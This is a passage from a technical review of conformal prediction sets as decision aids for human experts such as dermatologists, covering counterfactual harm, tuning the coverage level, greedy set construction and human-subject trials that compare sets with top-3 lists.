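At 95% coverage, even a dermatologist who finds nine in ten of the omitted diagnoses has to keep the loss rate below 4.7% to benefit from answering outside the set. That seems possible for a specialist who leaves the set only with strong evidence, such as a biopsy result that the model never saw, but less likely for one who leaves it on a hunch. As coverage rises, answering outside the set helps less because there are fewer omissions to rescue, but habitually second-guessing the sets does as much damage as before.

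De Toni and colleagues note that in most applications of interest, the expert may have information that the model lacks. They add that if the expert has no such information, one could argue that combining expert and model is not a worthy goal. The experiment therefore compared the rules under conditions that favor strict use, and in a setting where a human has relatively little to contribute. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez call for studies with domain experts such as doctors, but mention cost as an obstacle. Their study cost £7,150 with ordinary online workers.

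Before choosing a rule, a clinic could estimate r and l for its own staff by asking each dermatologist for the best answer within the set and the best answer overall, then comparing both with the confirmed diagnosis. At 90% coverage, the set would omit the correct diagnosis in only a few dozen of a few hundred cases, so the estimate of r would be rough.

### Right answers that the set takes away

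A gain in average accuracy can hide cases that the system made worse. Suppose a dermatologist correctly diagnoses 760 of 1,000 lesions when working alone and 870 when using prediction sets. The sets may have corrected 110 errors and caused none, or corrected 150 and caused 40. In the second case, 40 patients were misdiagnosed who would have been diagnosed correctly without the system.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm to capture these cases. A case's harm is 1 if the expert would have been right alone but would be wrong with the system, and 0 otherwise. The average harm is the share of all cases in which the system turns a right answer into a wrong one, which is 4% in the example with 40 patients.

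Nobody can observe this quantity directly, because an expert cannot diagnose the same lesion for the first time both with and without a set. The researchers therefore need an assumption about how people respond to sets. The stronger of their two assumptions, counterfactual monotonicity, is that an expert who would pick the true label from one set would also pick it from any subset that still contains it, everything else being equal. Working alone amounts to choosing from the full list of labels, so under this assumption an expert who is right alone would also be right with any set that contains the true label.

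Under this assumption, a set can cause harm only by omitting the true label in a case the expert would have got right. A clinic can therefore measure harm before it uses the system, by taking past diagnoses its doctors made alone and checking which of the correct ones the sets would have excluded. An earlier definition by Jonathan Richens and colleagues compares decisions made with the system to what the expert would have done alone, so a clinic using that definition might harm some patients in the process of measuring harm.

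No experiment can verify counterfactual monotonicity, and exceptions are easy to imagine. A dermatologist who would have said "melanoma" without the list might see "mole" beside it on a list of two, take this as a sign that the model rates the harmless diagnosis as more likely, and change their mind. The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, allows for such individuals. It requires only that when a smaller set contains the true label, people are on average at least as likely to pick that label from it as from a larger set that includes all the same labels. Experiments can check this, and the answers of the 2,751 participants broadly support it.

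With the weaker assumption, the data give a range for harm instead of a single figure. The lower end is the share of cases in which the expert is right alone and the set omits the truth. The upper end adds the share in which the expert is wrong alone and the set contains the truth. Suppose a dermatologist is right alone on 75% of lesions and uses sets with 90% coverage. On 6% of all lesions, the dermatologist is right alone but the set omits the truth. The set therefore contains the truth on the other 69% that the dermatologist gets right alone, and on 21% that they get wrong alone. Harm is between 6% and 27%, a range too wide to be reassuring. Straitouri and colleagues also found a large gap between the two ends in many of their results.

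To keep harm below a limit, they use conformal risk control, an extension of the method that sets the coverage threshold. It works for any loss that can only fall as the sets grow. The designer needs n past cases, each with its true label and the expert's unaided answer. For every possible threshold, they count the cases in which the expert was right and the set omits the truth. They then take the smallest threshold for which

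(count + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is harmful. With 199 past cases, a 5% limit permits nine harmful omissions and a 1% limit permits only one. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold can satisfy a 1% limit. Like the coverage guarantee, this guarantee holds on average over new cases and calibration sets, and here it relies on counterfactual monotonicity. Under the weaker assumption, the researchers control the two parts of the upper bound separately, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

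Under the stronger assumption, every harmful case is also an omission, so sets with 95% coverage already keep harm to 5% or less. Controlling harm directly has the advantage of accounting for the expert's ability. If the dermatologist would have been wrong on 40% of the lesions whose diagnosis the sets omit, a harm limit of 5% corresponds to a miscoverage rate of about 8.3%, so the sets can be shorter than those for 95% coverage.

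The researchers tested the method on the answers from the 2,751-person study. They also tested it on an older collection of 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people, using five classifiers and a statistical model of how people choose from a set. Every threshold caused some harm unless it kept the full label list. The method usually kept harm within the limit, but with small calibration sets it also ruled out some safe thresholds. The most accurate systems caused more than 1% harm, so keeping harm within that limit means giving up some accuracy.

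A 1% harm limit may still be the better choice in a clinic that has to justify each mistake to a patient. But this definition of harm treats all wrong answers alike, so calling a melanoma a mole counts the same as confusing two harmless growths. The calculation also holds only under strict use. Under lenient use, an expert may correctly choose a label the set omits or wrongly answer outside a set that contains the true one, and it is impossible to predict from unaided answers how often either will happen. Building the set around the expert's own first answer is another way to avoid excluding right answers.

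### Restricting actions in a game

Some tasks, unlike diagnosis, require a series of choices rather than a single answer, and one action changes the options for the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested strict use on such a task in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They recruited 1,600 online participants, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game.

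The game takes place on a forest map of 10 by 10 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile and the fire spreads at random to neighboring tiles, more easily where there are more trees. Burning tiles go out on their own after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

The researchers trained an AI agent on 150,000 simulated games to estimate the value of putting out each burning tile. At each step, the system rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1 and let the player choose only among tiles whose value was within a margin ε of the best. At ε = 1 the player could choose any burning tile, while at ε = 0 the highest-valued tile was almost always the only choice. The system also added a small random boost to the other tiles' values, so that the players' average results would change smoothly with ε and be easier to optimize. These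 action sets are not conformal, because they have no coverage guarantee and the game has no true label for them to cover.

Players did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. On a measure that counts the tiles that catch fire, they then scored 29.65% better than unaided players, who had a free choice, and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. The agent alone therefore did about 28% better than unaided players. Most of the benefit came from the agent, so a designer who could let it play alone would have to decide whether a further 2.31% justifies employing a person.

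That small margin may also be somewhat overestimated. The researchers tried 31 values of ε between 0 and 0.3, with 400 games for each, and reported the result at the values that did best. Picking the best of many noisy averages tends to favor a lucky one, and the reported significance level of 0.01 comes from a test at those chosen values. However, players beat the agent at several values of ε without any information the agent lacked. The framework allows for such information, for example what a doctor learns by talking with a patient, and people who have it might improve on the agent by more.

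The experiment had no lenient version, in which players would see the agent's preferred tiles but could choose others. Free players saw no advice, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of seeing those tiles from the benefit of being restricted to them. Omissions may also do less harm in the game than in diagnosis. Several tiles may be almost equally good to put out, so leaving the best one out of the set may matter little, whereas a doctor restricted to a set that omits a melanoma cannot make the right diagnosis. The result supports restricting choices when the model is much stronger than the person and there are many good options, but it is less informative about a clinic where the doctor is stronger than the model.

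### Empty sets and the off switch

A designer who chooses strict use must still decide what happens when a set is empty. With the plain score, a set is empty when even the top label's probability is too low to pass the threshold. If the threshold required a probability of at least 0.5, lesion A would get "mole", while lesions B and C would get empty sets.

In the 2,751-person study, participants who received an empty set could choose from all 16 categories, which works like deferral. The 2024 work on harm instead always includes the model's top label in the set. Under that rule, the dermatologist would have to enter "mole" for both B and C, and would be wrong 52% and 73% of the time, respectively. Both rules only add labels, so neither lowers coverage. Free choice is better if the expert's unaided accuracy on such cases is higher than the model's, which is likely when the model's top label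 has a probability of 0.27.

Empty sets become more common as classifiers improve. If a model's top label is right 98% of the time and the coverage target is 90%, about 10% of the sets must omit the true label. At most 2% can contain only wrong labels, so at least 8% must be empty. With a model this accurate, a designer can avoid most empty sets by raising the coverage target.

An override would also let experts answer outside sets that are not empty. Straitouri and colleagues wrote in their original proposal that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances, even if it restricts their choices in normal operation. If doctors used the override every day, this would amount to lenient use, with the same losses from leaving good sets. Requiring a written reason might discourage doctors from overriding on a hunch while still letting them enter a carcinoma that the biopsy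 has confirmed. The experiment with online workers does not test this middle option, because the lenient version offered "Other" on every question.

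## Choosing the coverage level that helps the expert most

A designer who has decided what the expert may do with a set still has to choose the coverage level, 1 − α. Conformal prediction works just as well at 80% or 99% as at 95%, which many would pick out of habit because it is the usual confidence level in statistics. If the sets are meant to help a dermatologist make correct diagnoses, the best level is the one at which the dermatologist gets the most diagnoses right.

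Under strict use, an answer can be right only if the set contains the true label, so

accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the set contains the true label.

Raising the coverage makes the prediction sets larger, and the right label is usually harder to pick from a larger set. The table gives an example with two invented doctors.

| Coverage | Trainee, when the set contains the truth | Trainee, all cases | Specialist, when the set contains the truth | Specialist, all cases |
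|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.78 | 0.772 | 0.93 | 0.921 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 0.836 | 0.94 | 0.893 |
| 85% | 0.94 | 0.799 | 0.96 | 0.816 |

The trainee does best at the middle level, 95%. Moving to 99% would add 64 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 lesions, even though the sets would contain the correct diagnosis more often. The specialist copes well with long lists, so moving from 99% to 95% would cause more errors by omitting correct diagnoses than it would prevent by shortening the lists.

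*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extreme users. An "expert verifier" always recognizes the true label if it is in the set, so their accuracy equals the coverage and is highest when the set includes every label. A random guesser picks any label in the set with equal probability, so their chance of being right is the average probability of the listed labels. For lesion B, that is 39.5% with "mole, melanoma" and 48% with "mole" alone. The average can never exceed the top label's probability, so the best set for a guesser always contains only the top label. A designer has to find out where real experts fall between these extremes.

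### Predicting accuracy from an expert's past mistakes

In their 2022 proposal, Straitouri and colleagues used an expert's unaided answers to estimate how well the expert would do at each coverage level.

The search is finite because the threshold is always one of the calibration scores. A clinic with 19 calibration photographs has only 19 possible thresholds, with coverage targets of 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. In general, m calibration cases allow m different systems.

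To predict the expert's answers, the method starts from a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true label, how often the expert picks each of the possible labels. Suppose that when a lesion is a melanoma, a dermatologist working alone answers "melanoma" 60% of the time, "mole" 20%, "seborrhoeic keratosis" 10% and "basal cell carcinoma" 10%. The method then applies a multinomial logit, a standard model of how people choose among options. Here, this amounts to deleting the labels outside the set and rescaling the rest so that they add up to 1:

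- With "melanoma, mole", the predicted accuracy is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.
- With "melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis", it is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 0.86.

Both sets contain two labels, including the correct one, but the second is easier for this dermatologist because it leaves out the diagnosis they most often confuse with melanoma.

The designer then needs a second group of labelled cases, separate from the calibration set. For each possible threshold, the method builds a prediction set for each of these cases. A case scores 0 if its set omits the true label, and otherwise scores the predicted chance that the expert picks that label. The average score is the estimated accuracy at that threshold. The method subtracts a margin of error from each estimate to get a lower bound, and keeps the threshold with the highest one.

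With 1,200 cases and 90% confidence, the margin is about 6 points. It is the same for every threshold, so it does not affect which one is chosen. The formal guarantee is that the chosen threshold gives an accuracy within twice the margin, or about 12.5 points, of the best one. This guarantee is weak, although the thresholds chosen in the simulations came much closer to the best. The margin covers only random variation in which cases the designer drew, so the guarantee does not hold if the logit model mispredicts how people choose.

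The model assumes that the relative appeal of two labels does not depend on what else is on the list. Under this assumption, this dermatologist would pick melanoma three times as often as mole whether the list had two labels or five. Psychologists have documented many settings where people violate this assumption. A doctor who sees only "melanoma, mole" might lean towards melanoma because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm.

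### How well the simulated experts did

Straitouri and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with ten labels, using simulated experts and classifiers of varying accuracy. Each cell in this table gives the expert's accuracy when using the sets.

| Classifier alone | Expert 0.3 | Expert 0.5 | Expert 0.7 | Expert 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
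| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Combining an expert with a classifier improves most on the better of the two when they are about equally accurate. An expert who is right 90% of the time neither gains nor loses from a classifier that is right 30% of the time, because the search can select prediction sets that exclude very few labels. Gains were larger with more labels. When the expert and the classifier were each right half the time, together they were right 83% of the time with 100 labels and 68% of the time with ten.

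As α increased from zero, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. More accurate experts did best with a smaller α, and so with longer sets, as with the invented specialist. A clinic that uses one coverage level for all its doctors will therefore probably produce sets that are too short for its best doctors and too long for its weakest.

The researchers then used CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, each with about 50 human answers. People working alone were right 94.7% of the time, and the best of three classifiers, a DenseNet, was right 96.4% of the time. Together, they had a predicted accuracy of 99.0%. With top-k lists, which hold the same number of labels for every image, the best predicted accuracy was 98.0%. But no person used the system. The researchers used the human answers only to fill in the confusion matrix and relied on the logit model for everything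 else.

The predicted accuracy of 99.0% is probably too high. The expert model depends only on the true label, so it makes a blurred photograph of a cat no harder for a person than a clear one. If the same images are hard for both the classifier and the person, the classifier produces long sets just when the person is least able to choose from them. Straitouri and colleagues partly checked this by sorting the images into three levels of difficulty, with a separate confusion matrix for each. The predicted accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.7% with the DenseNet and from 98.7% to 98.1% with the weakest classifier. Those results are still better than the expert or the classifier alone, but the predicted errors rose by about 30% and 45%, and three levels capture only some of the variation in difficulty.

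They also simulated experts who break the logit model's assumption. In the most extreme version, removing wrong labels from a set did not help the expert unless only the true label was left. Even these experts improved on CIFAR-10H, because the classifiers were so accurate that many sets contained only the true label. That improvement comes mostly from the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how people use longer sets.

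De Toni and colleagues later tested the logit model more directly by comparing its predictions with the answers from the 2,751-person study. The model tended to overestimate people's accuracy, but its predictions rose and fell with α much as their actual accuracy did. It is therefore more useful for choosing a coverage level than for predicting how accurate people will be with it.

### Learning the level from experts' answers

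*Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* drops the expert model and learns the best level by testing different ones on people. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and loses potential reward with each try of a poor option. Here the options are the m possible thresholds. In each round, an expert sees one case with the prediction set from one threshold, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

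A standard bandit method learns about one threshold from each answer. With 120 calibration cases, it needs 120 answers to try every threshold once. The 2023 method learns about many thresholds at a time by assuming counterfactual monotonicity. This means that removing wrong labels from a set never makes an expert miss the true one, so an expert who misses the true label in one set would also miss it in any larger set.

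Suppose that lesion B is a melanoma, which the model ranks second after mole, and that the dermatologist sees the top three diagnoses. If they answer "melanoma", they would also have been right with the top two, but wrong with a list of one, which contains only "mole". If they answer "mole", they would also have been wrong with four or five diagnoses, and with the list of one, because it omits melanoma. In that case, we don't know only whether they would have been right with two.

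The method works as follows:

1. List all the thresholds still in contention and show an expert a case with the set from the middle one.
2. Work out from the answer which other thresholds would have led to a right or wrong answer. This settles at least about half of them.
3. Show the next case with the middle threshold of those still open, and repeat until every threshold has a new result.
4. Compare the average accuracy of the thresholds, drop any that are clearly worse than another, and start again.

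Each pass takes about log₂ m cases, so 120 thresholds need about seven answers instead of 120.

The regret of such a search is the expected number of right answers lost compared with using the best threshold from the start. In a search planned for T cases, the regret after t cases is at most of order √(t log m log T), whereas the standard method's bound is of order √(m t log T). With 1,000 calibration cases, √m is about 32 and √(log m) is about 3. These formulas leave out constant factors, so the actual reduction in regret may differ from this ratio.

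The 2,751-person study had collected answers for every set that any threshold could produce, so the researchers could replay the search with real answers on 1,080 images. Over 30 runs, the methods that used monotonicity lost the fewest right answers. The best variant always tries the threshold with the highest plausible accuracy, although its authors have not proved a bound for it. Participants were also more accurate with the levels that the new methods found than with the level chosen by the 2022 logit method.

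The search needs the true label after each answer. A clinic confirms only some diagnoses, so it would do better to run the search beforehand on photographs with known diagnoses and then keep the chosen level fixed. The shortcut also works only if experts must answer from the set. Otherwise, they might be right even when the set omits the true label.

### Does monotonicity hold?

Experiments can test only the weaker version of the assumption, interventional monotonicity, which concerns averages. The researchers had too few answers per image to check images one by one, so they grouped the images by difficulty. In the three harder groups, both the more and the less competent participants were more accurate with smaller sets. On easy images, people were nearly always right whatever the size of the set.

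Set size was probably not the only cause of this pattern. The smaller a set is, the higher the classifier must rank the true label for the set to contain it. The small sets in the comparison therefore came from images that the classifier handled well, and people may have found those images easier too. Grouping by difficulty reduces this problem but does not remove it.

To test how much it would matter if the assumption failed, the researchers shuffled the right and wrong answers among the sets that contained the true label, so that smaller sets no longer helped. When they did this for every image, the threshold found by the best search method gave accuracy 3.8% below the optimum, so relying on a false assumption would have lowered accuracy only slightly in this task.

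A search can also work without monotonicity. In the wildfire game, ε sets how far the system narrows the player's choices, and a small change in ε can change the average score only slightly. Straitouri and colleagues used this fact in a search that divides the range of ε into intervals, tries the midpoint of each, discards intervals whose results are far below the best, and halves the rest. It found a good ε with fewer games than a search that spread its tries evenly. But the run they illustrate used 30,000 games, and few clinics could collect that many answers. The participants had played only 16,000, so the search had to reuse some recorded games.

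### What tuning does to the coverage guarantee

The usual coverage guarantee requires the designer to choose α without looking at the calibration set. The rank argument is based on how often a new score falls at or below, say, the 18th-smallest of 19 calibration scores. It no longer applies if the designer looks at the scores before choosing between the 18th and the 15th.

A designer might notice a large gap between the 15th and 16th scores and set the threshold at the 15th, because this makes the sets much shorter for a small drop in target coverage. But some large gaps arise by chance, and a threshold just below such a gap tends to give true coverage lower than the target.

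Both search methods compare thresholds taken from one calibration set, so they lose the marginal coverage guarantee. Straitouri and colleagues rely instead on the Beta distribution of coverage, which shows that a large calibration set usually gives coverage close to the target. Across 100 random splits of the data, the chosen α varied little and measured coverage was close to the target, usually slightly above it.

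Strictly speaking, the Beta distribution describes a level fixed in advance. For a level chosen by search, the designer needs a statement that holds for all the candidate levels together. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, provide one for cases drawn independently from the same population. With probability 1 − δ, the true coverage of every possible threshold is at least the share of calibration scores at or below it, minus

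√(log(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of calibration cases. For 1,000 cases and 90% confidence, this margin is 3.9 points. A designer who wants to be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage must therefore use a threshold that 93.9% of the calibration scores do not exceed. For a level fixed in advance, a target slightly above 91% would do. With 100 calibration cases the margin is 12.2 points, so even the largest score would support a claim of only 87.8%.

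Another option is to choose α on one group of cases and compute the final threshold from a separate group. This restores the marginal guarantee but leaves fewer cases for each step. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla note that, with splitting, the sets may also be slightly larger or smaller on new cases than they were when the designer chose α.

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets α depend on the data by replacing the ranks with e-values, which are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 for the true label. The set excludes any label whose e-value reaches 1/α. The new guarantee is that the miss rate divided by the chosen α is at most 1 on average, so the miss rate can exceed α in some cases if it is far enough below α in others. For example, a system that uses α = 0.05 for half of its cases and α = 0.20 for the other half could miss 6% of the first half and 16% of the second,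 because the ratios, 1.2 and 0.8, average 1.

*Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this freedom to train a neural network that picks a different α for each case. However, sets built with e-values are generally slightly larger than standard ones for the same α. The network is also trained for small sets and high coverage rather than the expert's accuracy, so this method does not replace the search for the level that helps experts most.

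The lost guarantee matters most if the clinic has told a regulator that its sets contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time. In that case, it should choose α on separate data. A clinic that cares instead about correct diagnoses can measure them directly on new cases, and the accuracy bound in the 2022 search does not rely on the coverage guarantee.

### When the best set skips a likely label

With the usual scores, a conformal set always consists of the model's top-ranked labels, and all the methods so far adjust how many of them to include. De Toni and colleagues show that the best set for a given expert may skip some labels and include lower-ranked ones.

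In their example, a case has three possible labels, X, Y and Z, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expert never confuses Y with Z. When the truth is Y or Z, however, the expert wrongly picks X 40% of the time if it is available. When the truth is X, the expert guesses among the listed labels. The expected accuracy for each set is as follows:

| Set | Expected accuracy | Can a conformal set take this form? |
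|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | Yes |
| X, Y | 0.41 | Yes |
| X, Y, Z | 0.49 | Yes |
| Y, Z | 0.60 | No |

The best set leaves out X, the most probable label. This set always fails when the true label is X, but the expert is bad at recognizing X anyway, and they always tell Y and Z apart when X is not an option. The set has 60% coverage but leads to fewer wrong answers than the full list, which has 100% coverage.

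With five diagnoses, a designer could try all 31 nonempty sets. Sixteen labels have 65,535 such sets, but 100 labels have more than 10³⁰. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large instance in a reasonable time. Their proof uses the problem of finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Each person stands for a label, and the expert confuses two labels only when the corresponding people don't know each other, so the largest such group gives the best set.

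Even finding a set guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best one is hard. With L labels, offering only the most probable label gives at least 1/L of the best possible accuracy, because that label has probability at least 1/L. De Toni and colleagues prove that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee a substantially better fraction in every case.

They therefore propose a greedy algorithm. It estimates a set's accuracy by multiplying each listed label's probability by the chance that the expert would pick that label if it were true, then adding up the results. The chance comes from the same logit model as in the 2022 method. In round k, the algorithm considers only the model's top k labels. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever label gives the highest estimated accuracy, until all k are in. After L rounds, it returns the set with the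 highest estimated accuracy from any round. Each round ends with the full top-k list, so the algorithm checks every set that conformal prediction could produce, and the set it returns has an estimated accuracy at least as high as any of those.

The algorithm does not find the best set in the example above. A set with one label has an estimated accuracy equal to that label's probability, so the algorithm begins every round with X and never removes it. However, it can skip a lower-ranked label. Suppose Y is the confusing label instead, and the expert never mixes up X and Z. The algorithm then starts with X and adds Z, for an estimated accuracy of 0.65. Adding Y would lower this to 0.51, so the algorithm returns "X, Z", which no conformal method could produce from this ranking.

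De Toni and colleagues tested the algorithm on photographs like those in the 2,751-person study, with four levels of visual noise. They again simulated the experts, using a confusion matrix of real people's unaided answers.

| Noise level | Expert alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 95 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
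| 110 | 0.771 | 0.857 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| 125 | 0.603 | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.874 |

The greedy sets did as well as the best sets found by exhaustive search. But they beat conformal sets by at most 1.4 points, and at the two middle noise levels the difference was no larger than the usual variation between runs. Most of the benefit over working alone came from having a well-chosen set of either kind.

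Gains were larger on artificial data, especially with many labels and weak experts. With 50 labels, a 70% accurate classifier and a 38% accurate expert, greedy sets led to 81.8% accuracy and the best conformal sets to 72.7%. In the ten-label tasks that the researchers examined closely, the greedy sets were longer on average but paired the true label with the expert's most common mistake only a third to a half as often. Coverage was again a poor guide to accuracy. In one task, the greedy sets contained the true label 50% of the time and the plain conformal sets 64%, yet the expert was more accurate with the greedy sets (36.4% compared with 34.0%).

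The comparison favored conformal prediction because the researchers reported its results at whichever α did best on the test data. More importantly, it also favored the greedy algorithm, because the simulated experts, unlike real dermatologists, followed exactly the logit model that the algorithm used to build its sets.

Confusion between particular labels also matters when a clinic has several doctors to choose from. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) leaves the conformal set unchanged and uses a greedy algorithm to choose which experts to consult. Classification was more accurate with this approach than with simpler ways of choosing experts, or with the same approach applied to top-k lists. A clinic could use it to send a case with the set "mole, melanoma" to the dermatologist who is best at telling those two apart, without removing a likely diagnosis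 from the list.

Removing a plausible diagnosis from the set could confuse people who expect it to show the most plausible ones. A dermatologist who sees "mole, seborrhoeic keratosis" may conclude that the model assigned melanoma a low probability, when the algorithm left it out only because the dermatologist tends to confuse it with the others. The study of 2,751 participants doesn't show how people would react to such sets, because every set it used came from the top of the classifier's ranking.

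## Testing sets on people against lists of fixed length

A clinic could give its dermatologists a shortlist without conformal prediction by showing the model's three most probable diagnoses for every lesion, which takes no calibration. For lesion A, this top-3 list would include melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis alongside "mole", although the model gives both very low probabilities. For lesion C, it would leave out basal cell carcinoma, which has a probability of 0.18. A conformal set avoids both problems by varying in length from case to case, but only an experiment can show whether people make better decisions as a result.

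### What a fair test needs

A comparison of sets with fixed-length lists should assign people to groups at random. If a clinic gave sets only to the dermatologists who asked for them, and they made fewer mistakes than their colleagues, they might simply be better at the job. One group should work without any aid, because otherwise the clinic could find that sets beat top-3 lists without learning that both make dermatologists less accurate. The two aids should also have the same coverage. If the sets contained the right diagnosis 98% of the time and the lists only 85%, a difference in accuracy might be due entirely to coverage and not to varying the length.

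The test cases have to come from the same population as the calibration cases, with no selection by the experimenters. In an earlier experiment on people, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller picked some images because the model's top label was wrong. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, object that such selection invalidates the coverage guarantee. In a milder case, Jessica Hullman reported on a statistics blog in 2024 that coverage in her lab's experiment with 1,000 labels was somewhat higher for the images people saw than for the pool they came from.

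The last requirement is to compare every group with the model working alone. Sets may help people a great deal and still leave them less accurate than the model. In that case, a designer who cares only about accuracy should let the model answer.

Hullman and colleagues question whether accuracy is the right measure. A doctor may correctly judge that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis for a photograph and still be marked wrong because this patient has psoriasis. With random assignment and many photographs, such cases affect all groups about equally, so the groups can still be compared. Hullman and colleagues also object that accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equally bad. This objection is harder to answer, because adding more photographs does not fix the problem.

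### Three tasks and 450 people

Cresswell and colleagues ran a trial that meets these requirements. They recruited 450 adults online and assigned each at random to one of three tasks and one of three groups, with 50 people in each combination. One group had no aid, one saw a top-3 list, and one saw a conformal set built with the RAPS score.

In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a common object, such as a bucket or a candle, for 0.22 seconds and chose among 20 labels. The photographs come from ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed from deliberately awkward angles. In the second task, they chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. In the third, they read a sentence from Wikipedia and decided which of 20 types a highlighted name belonged to, for example "politician" or "sports league".

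To match coverage, the researchers measured how often the top-3 lists missed the true label on the calibration cases, and used that rate as α for the conformal sets. The models' results on the test cases were as follows:

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration cases | 2,000 | 1,180 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of top-3 lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
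| Coverage of conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of conformal sets | 1.68 labels | 2.49 labels | 1.82 labels |

The match was imperfect on the emotion task, where the top-3 lists had a small advantage because they contained the right answer 2.6 points more often than the conformal sets did.

Each participant practiced on 20 examples and then answered 100 questions about photographs or 50 about text. They always saw every label and could choose any of them, so this was lenient use. They learned the right answer after each response and earned a bonus for accuracy. They did not see the model's probabilities or its ranking of the labels.

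Participants saw a coverage figure. In the emotion task, for example, they read that there was "a 92% probability the answer is one of" the labels shown. This wording presents marginal coverage as the probability for a single comment, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for cases with large sets. The trial therefore tested sets together with a slightly misleading description of them, though many real systems would probably describe them in a similar way.

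### Accuracy with sets and with lists

The researchers treated each person's accuracy over all their questions as one observation and compared the group averages. For each comparison, the table gives a p-value and an effect size d. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the expected direction, if the two conditions were equally good. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of participants' accuracy within a group.

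| Comparison | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 list better than no aid | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 |
| Conformal set better than no aid | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p < 0.00001, d about 1 | p < 0.00001, d about 1 |
| Conformal set better than top-3 list | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p = 0.0008, d = 0.7 |

People did better with conformal sets than with top-3 lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, their average accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists. Judging from the p-values, people without an aid were right about 48% of the time. All three groups were more accurate than the model on the photographs, where it scored 83.3%, but less accurate on the names, where it scored 91.1%.

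These results are unlikely to be due to chance. The tests were one-sided, checking only for an advantage of sets over lists, which halves the p-values. But all three p-values stay below the usual limit of 0.05 even when doubled, and the result was the same in three separate groups of people. The researchers registered their plan in advance and departed from it twice, though neither change looks like an attempt to rescue a failed result. They replaced a collection of Twitter posts with the Wikipedia sentences after finding that many of the posts were not in English, and they switched to a simpler statistical test.

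The effect sizes are hard to interpret because they depend on how many comments each person judged. With only 50 each, luck in the comments people got and in their guesses would spread their scores by about 7 points even if everyone were equally skilled. The actual spread was about 9 points, so most of it was luck. If each person had judged 200 comments, the same 3.7-point difference would have given a d of nearly 0.6 instead of 0.4. The difference itself, 37 fewer mistakes per 1,000 comments, is more useful to a designer.

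In the 2,751-person study, people did better when they had to choose from the set, but the trial by Cresswell and colleagues shows that sets can also help people who are free to ignore them, at least if they practice first and get feedback after every answer. Few doctors get feedback that quickly, and some never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

### Speed, and how often people used the sets

Sets made people clearly faster only on the names, compared with both no aid (p = 0.00006) and top-3 lists (p = 0.00004), with d = 0.9 in each case. On the photographs, people with sets had the lowest average time, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07 against no aid and 0.2 against lists). On the emotion task, people without an aid were fastest, though again not significantly. Participants had no time limit, but most of their pay was a fixed amount, so they had a reason to finish quickly.

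Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading and weighing a set can cancel the time saved by having fewer labels to consider. If so, a clinic should not expect sets to save dermatologists time.

The researchers also recorded how often people chose a label from the set or list they saw.

| Task | Stated coverage | Answers from the top-3 list | Answers from the conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
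| Photographs | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

People used the conformal sets at rates close to the stated coverage, but used the top-3 lists slightly more than that coverage justified. Cresswell and colleagues think the varying length of the sets may help people see when to trust them.

The figures only weakly support this idea. Someone who answered outside the set 8% of the time, at random, would also match a coverage of 92%, without any sense of which sets were wrong. A longer list is also more likely to include the answer a person already had in mind, so people can choose from a top-3 list more often without relying on it more. The top-3 lists for emotions contained the right label 94.4% of the time, so answering from them 94% of the time was hardly excessive.

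On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were wrong 40.9% of the time, but the sets omitted the right label for only 8.2% of comments. Even if people got every one of those comments wrong, about four in five of their mistakes occurred when the set included the right label. Choosing labels outside the set at the wrong time was not the main problem on this task.

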